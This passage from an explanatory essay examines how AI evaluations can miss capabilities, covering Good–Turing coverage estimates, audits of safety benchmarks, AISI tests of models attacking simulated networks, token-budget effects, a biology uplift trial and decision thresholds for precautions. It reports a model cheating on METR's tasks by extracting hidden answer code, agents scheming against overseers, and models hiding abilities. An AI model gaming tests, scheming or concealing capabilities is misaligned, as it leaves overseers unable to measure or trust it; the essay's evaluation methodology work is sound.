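Here f₃ is the number of items seen exactly three times, and so on. The formula works reasonably well when t is at most 1 but is unstable for larger t. Li, Xin and colleagues set t to 100, which multiplies f₃ by a million, so a small chance variation in the counts would dominate the estimate. They therefore used a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms.

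| Model | Items | Seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | theorems | 868 | 1,064 |
| ChatGPT-4o | theorems | 702 | 1,189 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | theorems | 100 | 515 |
| Llama 3 70B | diseases | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | diseases | 763 | 763 |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o has the higher estimated total because rare items made up a larger share of its counts. Li, Xin and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their knowledge. The theorem results don't fit that summary very well, since seven of the nine models had named more than half of their estimated total.

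The larger estimates are also hard to check. The researchers accurately predicted how many new theorems a hidden part of their data contained, but that part was at most three times as large as the part they used. The totals in the table extrapolate to 100 times as much data. The 20 items in a list also aren't independent draws, because a model that has just named a theorem is unlikely to name it again in the same list.

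Clearer instructions and more random sampling raised both the number of items seen and the estimated total. Because the estimate depends on the instructions, it seems better to read it as the number of items that one prompt and one sampling method would eventually bring out than as a measure of everything the model knows. Li, Xin and colleagues also acknowledge that naming a theorem is different from understanding it. A similar count of hacking techniques would show how many a model could name, but not how many it could carry out.

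### What existing test suites leave out

Most published audits of AI safety tests look at category coverage. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed set of prompts for bypassing safeguards. Another 33 searched for new examples of anticipated risks. Five tested problems that are well known in machine learning but usually left out of safety tests, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

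Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) stated which risks they left out, and only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. If a benchmark scores a rude email and a deleted backup as equal failures, a high pass rate gives little reassurance about the worst outcomes. Sample coverage has the same weakness.

Even a category with many tests may have poor condition coverage. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 agent benchmarks with a list of ten risk categories. Nine benchmarks focused mainly on risks from several agents interacting, the most for any category, but all nine used isolated environments and a fixed set of tools. Of all 40, 26 gave agents only a fixed set of tools, and just five used environments more realistic than a basic sandbox or a simulation. None focused on robustness, which includes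 whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords a request.

Memory risks are another example. Seven benchmarks focus on them, and the six dedicated to memory all test deliberate attacks, such as planting false information in an agent's records. None tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when software shortens a long conversation to save space, which could happen without an attacker. Li, Fung and colleagues conclude that coverage counts often overstate the depth of testing. One of the researchers assigned the categories and AI models then checked them, so other reviewers might have classified some benchmarks differently.

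Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, instead tried to measure what a benchmark misses. They looked at agents that use tools such as email and banking software, and counted an unsafe case as new only if preventing it required a new safety rule. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model turns each case in an existing benchmark into a rule that would have prevented the unsafe action.
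2. The researchers reduce these to a short list that still covers the benchmark.
3. Another language model invents sequences of tool use that could go wrong, then writes realistic requests that would lead to them.
4. The agent attempts these requests with the rules added to its instructions. Any case that is still unsafe after the last rule counts as uncovered.

Between 6% and 78% of the generated cases were uncovered for three inexpensive models in 12 environments, compared with 7% to 13% for GPT-5 in five environments.

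These percentages are shares of the cases a language model invented, so they don't show what share of all unsafe behaviour the benchmarks miss. They also depend on the agent. A weak model may break a rule it has been given, and the case then counts as uncovered even though the benchmark included the problem. This could explain part of the difference between GPT-5 and the weaker models.

Chen and colleagues found that the share of uncovered cases rose as they generated more cases and then levelled off, which they interpret as gradually approaching fuller coverage. But any share tends to settle as the sample grows, even if every uncovered case needs a different rule, so the levelling off does not show that new problems had run out.

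Grouping the uncovered cases by the rule each one needs, then counting the rules that only one case needs, would be more informative. Good–Turing could then estimate the chance that the next uncovered case needs a new rule.

### What the estimate assumes

Good–Turing assumes that testers draw their prompts at random from a defined population, such as all the requests that customers send in a month. Red-teamers usually follow up anything interesting instead. Suppose that after each of the 20 behaviours seen once, the tester tries a similar prompt and gets the same behaviour again. There are now 420 runs and no behaviour has been seen only once, so the estimated chance of something new falls from 5% to zero, even though the tester has learned nothing about the unseen behaviours. Follow-up attempts are useful for other purposes, but the tester should leave them out of this calculation.

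The estimate also depends on what counts as one kind of behaviour. If testers treat every transcript as unique, each of the 400 runs shows a kind seen only once, and the estimated chance of something new is 100%. If they sort transcripts only into "harmful" and "harmless" and have seen several of each, the estimate is zero. Chen and colleagues sorted their uncovered cases a second time, by what went wrong, at which step and in what situation. In most environments, more than half of the cases were still new by this standard, but the rest repeated patterns already in the benchmark. Testers should therefore fix the sorting rule before they see the results, and choose one that separates behaviours needing different safeguards.

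Sorting errors matter most among the rare kinds. If 8 of the 20 behaviours seen once are misfiled examples of common ones, the estimated missing mass falls from 5% to 3%, and the lower bound on unseen kinds from 20 to about 7. Checking those 20 transcripts by hand takes little time and could greatly improve both estimates.

A single run may also show several kinds of behaviour, as *Assurances in Software Testing* notes for program inputs. For example, an agent might leak a password and delete a file in the same session. When this can happen, f₁/n estimates the expected number of new kinds in the next run, which is at least as high as the chance of seeing any new kind.

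### The tool that nobody supplied

The Good–Turing estimate covers only behaviour that could have appeared in the tests. If the agent needs a command line to delete the backups, it cannot do so in the developer's 400 runs, which had no command line, so the 5% doesn't include that behaviour. The developer could make a million more runs without a command line and bring sample coverage close to 100%, but still learn nothing about what the agent does with one. The estimate also misses any ability that a model hides in every run.

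Suppose that after release, 10% of sessions include a command line and the rest resemble the tests. If C is the unknown sample coverage for sessions with a command line, then:

coverage in use = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × C

C could be anything from 0% to 100%, so coverage in use could be from 85.5% to 95.5%. For an attacker who always supplies a command line, coverage is C, and the 400 runs give no information about C.

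Hopman and colleagues, cited by Li, Fung and colleagues, tested agents for scheming, which means covertly working against the people overseeing them. Removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. The experiment measured what agents tend to do rather than what they can do, but a tester who had left out that tool would have badly underestimated how often the agents schemed.

The developer should therefore estimate sample coverage separately for each condition and publish the list of conditions it didn't try. Testing all eight combinations 400 times each would take 3,200 runs. If that is too many, it makes sense to start with the combinations that include a command line, since an attacker would probably want one even if few ordinary customers use one.

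## What released systems show, and how developers decide without a clear result

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how easily a few attempts can miss a capability, even with suitable tools and a large token budget. The model was tested on The Last Ones, the simulated company network mentioned earlier, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model finished the attack, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens.

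If the true success rate was 30%, three attempts would all fail 34% of the time (0.7³), and five would all fail 17% of the time. A tester who stopped after three attempts could easily have reported that no model could complete the attack.

Counting completed steps might not have corrected the mistake. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but three of its ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished the attack. A tester who saw only Mythos Preview's failed runs would have thought it only slightly better than Opus 4.6.

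In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. These results don't establish that the newer Mythos checkpoint was twice as reliable as the earlier one, because results at least as far apart as theirs would occur about 37% of the time if both had the same success rate. The April result alone is compatible with any success rate from 7% to 65%.

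The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial attack that the April version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts. If AISI had also made ten attempts in April, and both versions were equally likely to succeed, all three successes would fall in the second ten about 11% of the time by chance. The newer checkpoint was probably better, since AISI found it stronger overall, but the April version may also have had a small chance of completing Cooling Tower.

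These successes are evidence of the capability only under the conditions AISI tested. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but does not claim to know how it would do against well-defended ones.

### When a larger budget changes the answer

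Some reported limits disappear when the same model gets more computing power. AISI defines a model's time horizon in cybersecurity as how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. In its work on computing budgets, AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated horizon from roughly two hours to 14. Evaluators who tested only with the smaller budget would have concluded that a ten-hour task was well beyond these models.

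The larger budget was also cheap enough for almost any attacker. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and under $60 at most. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $100. That figure is more useful than the 10% success rate for judging who could use the capability.

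AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points for each. At that rate, the model would score about zero with 1 million tokens, so a model that fails completely at a small budget may still do fairly well at a large one.

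But plenty of failures have nothing to do with the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models gained when their budgets rose well above the usual level:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
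| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On HealthBench, a token budget about 600 times as large made almost no difference, so the models were probably not limited by a lack of tokens. The SWE-Bench Pro result is weaker evidence because the budget less than doubled. The FrontierMath gain comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

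A tester can check whether a budget was large enough by looking at how fast the score was still rising when the test ended. McFadyen and colleagues use this measure:

growth at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

The result is in points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million is gaining at a rate of about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 point as a plateau. On AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still gaining faster than that at 50 million tokens, so their remaining failures are weak evidence that they lack the capability. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, which the researchers interpret as a limit of the model itself. A different scaffold might still raise its score.

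### When the scoring rule changes the answer

Results can also depend heavily on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, which is normally the length of task that a model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

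METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Every row uses the same model and the same runs, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

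Counting a run as a failure because the model stole the answer can create a false negative, since the model might have been able to work the answer out. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it didn't show. Leaving such runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. It would be better to close the loopholes and run those tasks again. If the test is for hacking ability, though, some of the cheating is itself a positive result.

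METR still had to judge how dangerous the model was. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

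This is a reasonable inference, but the trend is least reliable for a model that departs from it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that cybersecurity time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend implied. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

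### A biology trial that found no clear effect

Some dangerous capabilities depend on what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants were randomly assigned either to use leading language models as well as the internet (77 people) or to use the internet alone (76 people). They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

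Four people with language models (5.2% of that group) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was large enough to detect a difference at the success rates Hong and colleagues expected, about 19% without language models and 40% with them. The real rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone might have thought beforehand that the models were equally likely to double the odds or have no effect. A trial like this would find no significant difference 64% of the time if the models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they had no effect. Learning only that the trial found no significant difference should therefore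 lower that person's probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If they had instead considered a tripling and no effect equally likely, their probability of a tripling should fall from 50% to about 22%, because the trial had a 73% chance of detecting one.

The participants' partial progress suggests that the models helped somewhat. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the group with language models than of the group without them. In cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it should count for less than the planned comparison.

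The participants may also have been poor at eliciting the models' capabilities. They had four hours of general training, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. The models themselves often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing DNA sequences.

Hong and colleagues say their result may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. It applies to novices using mid-2025 models without special software. For that group, it is decent evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't show how much a skilled user or a newer model could achieve.

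### Old models in new papers

Many published claims about what AI can't do rest on models that were already out of date. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. It compared each paper's best model with the best one available at the time, using an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

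The size of the gap is uncertain because fewer than one in five of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For most of the rest, the audit used an assumed test date of 180 days before publication. The median gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, though these papers may have been prepared more carefully than most.

Many papers also leave out how the researchers ran the model. Among papers with full text, 21% of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode said whether it was on, and only about 6% of those that tested a model able to use tools said whether it had access to any. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader of such an abstract could easily mistake one model's failure without tools for a limit of the technology.

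The audit found no evidence that researchers who report failures use especially weak models. Papers with negative conclusions tested models no further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones did. The audit did not rerun any tests, so nobody knows how many negative findings a better model would reverse.

The same lag weakens negative findings more than positive ones. A newer model can usually do what an older one could, although AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. An old positive result therefore remains useful, while an old failure is weak evidence about later models. A published failure should substantially lower anyone's estimate for a current system only if the report covers a recent model, gives a date and fully describes the test conditions.

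### Acting on a capability nobody has confirmed

Developers often have to decide before better evidence arrives. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

OpenAI has several times chosen to act before it had a clear result. Its Preparedness Framework has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological and chemical risks. In February 2026, its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* gave that model the same rating for cybersecurity. Both ratings were precautions, made because OpenAI could not rule out that the models had crossed the threshold, though it did not claim definitive evidence that they had.

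OpenAI tightened controls on GPT-6 Astra before concluding that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached that level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. Waiting for that conclusion could have delayed the stricter controls by 25 days.

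The phrase "cannot rule out" is compatible with both a 2% and a 90% chance that the capability is present. It explains why a developer took a precaution, but it doesn't tell outsiders how strong the evidence was, just as they can't interpret zero successes without knowing the number of attempts. A developer could publish a rough probability and the main reasons for it, even if the details of the tests have to stay secret.

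### How probable is probable enough?

A standard result from decision theory gives the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile. Let P be the probability that the capability is present, C_unneeded the cost of a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary, and C_missed the loss from leaving out one that was needed. The expected loss from acting is (1 − P) × C_unneeded, and the expected loss from not acting is P × C_missed. Acting is better when:

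P > C_unneeded / (C_unneeded + C_missed)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as an unneeded safeguard, the threshold for adding the safeguard is 1/21, or about 5%. In the earlier example that started from 30%, ten failures left a 13% chance that the capability was present, so the developer should add the safeguard.

The probability of a hidden capability that justifies a safeguard differs from one safeguard to another. Suppose that missing the capability would cause a loss of 100 units, while unnecessary monitoring would cause a loss of 1 and an unnecessary long delay a loss of 25. Monitoring is then worthwhile above about 1%, and the delay only above 20%. At a probability of 10%, the developer should monitor the model but release it on time. The threshold is higher for a less effective safeguard. If a safeguard would prevent only half of the harm, the loss from omitting it is halved, and a threshold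 of 5% rises to about 9%.

Critics can object that this rule forces developers to presume that every dangerous capability is present. Nobody can prove that a capability is absent, because someone can always imagine another tool or a better prompt that might have revealed it. If the harm is large enough, even a remote possibility will exceed the threshold, and testing will no longer affect the decision.

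However, a hidden capability can be possible without having a 5% probability. When a model lacks the necessary knowledge, has stopped improving with larger budgets and still fails after training on the task, the probability that it has the capability may be far below 5%. The evidence on HealthBench and the low plateau of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that some failures are less ambiguous than others. A developer misuses the rule by raising the probability for every untried condition without asking how likely that condition is to matter.

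The rule does accept many unnecessary safeguards, however. Suppose a developer considers 100 capabilities, each with a 5% chance of being present, and that an unneeded safeguard does 1 unit of harm while a missed capability does 20. Protecting against all 100 produces 95 unneeded safeguards on average, which do 95 units of harm, but it prevents 5 × 20 = 100 units, so it is slightly better than doing nothing. If the true probability were 1%, the same policy would do 99 units of harm to prevent 20, so exaggerating the probabilities for safety's sake can do more harm than good.

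The objection is strongest when the stakes are extreme. If a miss would be 10,000 times as bad as an unneeded safeguard, the threshold is about 0.01%, and hardly any evidence could bring the probability for a serious candidate below it. The choice then depends almost entirely on how developers value the harm and the safeguard, so they should publish those values along with the probability. They can still use the evidence to decide which capabilities to guard against most heavily.

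### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very low estimates have a further problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained using risks such as disasters at particle accelerators. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

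In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another study found errors in about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or copying slips.

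Suppose a tester calculates a 0.1% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. There is also a 5% chance that the calculation is badly wrong, perhaps because the tester left out an important tool or the model was hiding its ability. If it is wrong, the probability goes back to the 30% that the tester started with. The total is then:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 1.6%

The total of 1.6% is 16 times the calculated figure of 0.1%. It is still below a threshold of 5%, but a developer who thinks a miss would be 100 times as bad as an unneeded safeguard should act at about 1%. More failed attempts of the same kind would barely lower the total. Even if they cut the calculated figure to 0.01%, the total would fall only to 1.5%.

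Ord and colleagues argue that an error in a moderate risk estimate could just as easily mean the true risk is lower as higher, but that almost any correction to an estimate already close to zero will raise it. They also suggest looking for a second argument that does not depend on the first, in response to the objection that every argument might be flawed and so no evidence could ever be good enough.

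In the example, if a second argument also has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%. If either argument is enough to justify the 0.1% figure, the total falls from 1.6% to below 0.2%. This works only if the arguments can't fail for the same reason. Two rounds of testing with the same scaffold and grader would share most of their weaknesses. A test that doesn't find the capability and a check of what the developer removed from the training data have much less in common, so together they are better evidence that the capability is absent than a more extensive version of either one alone.
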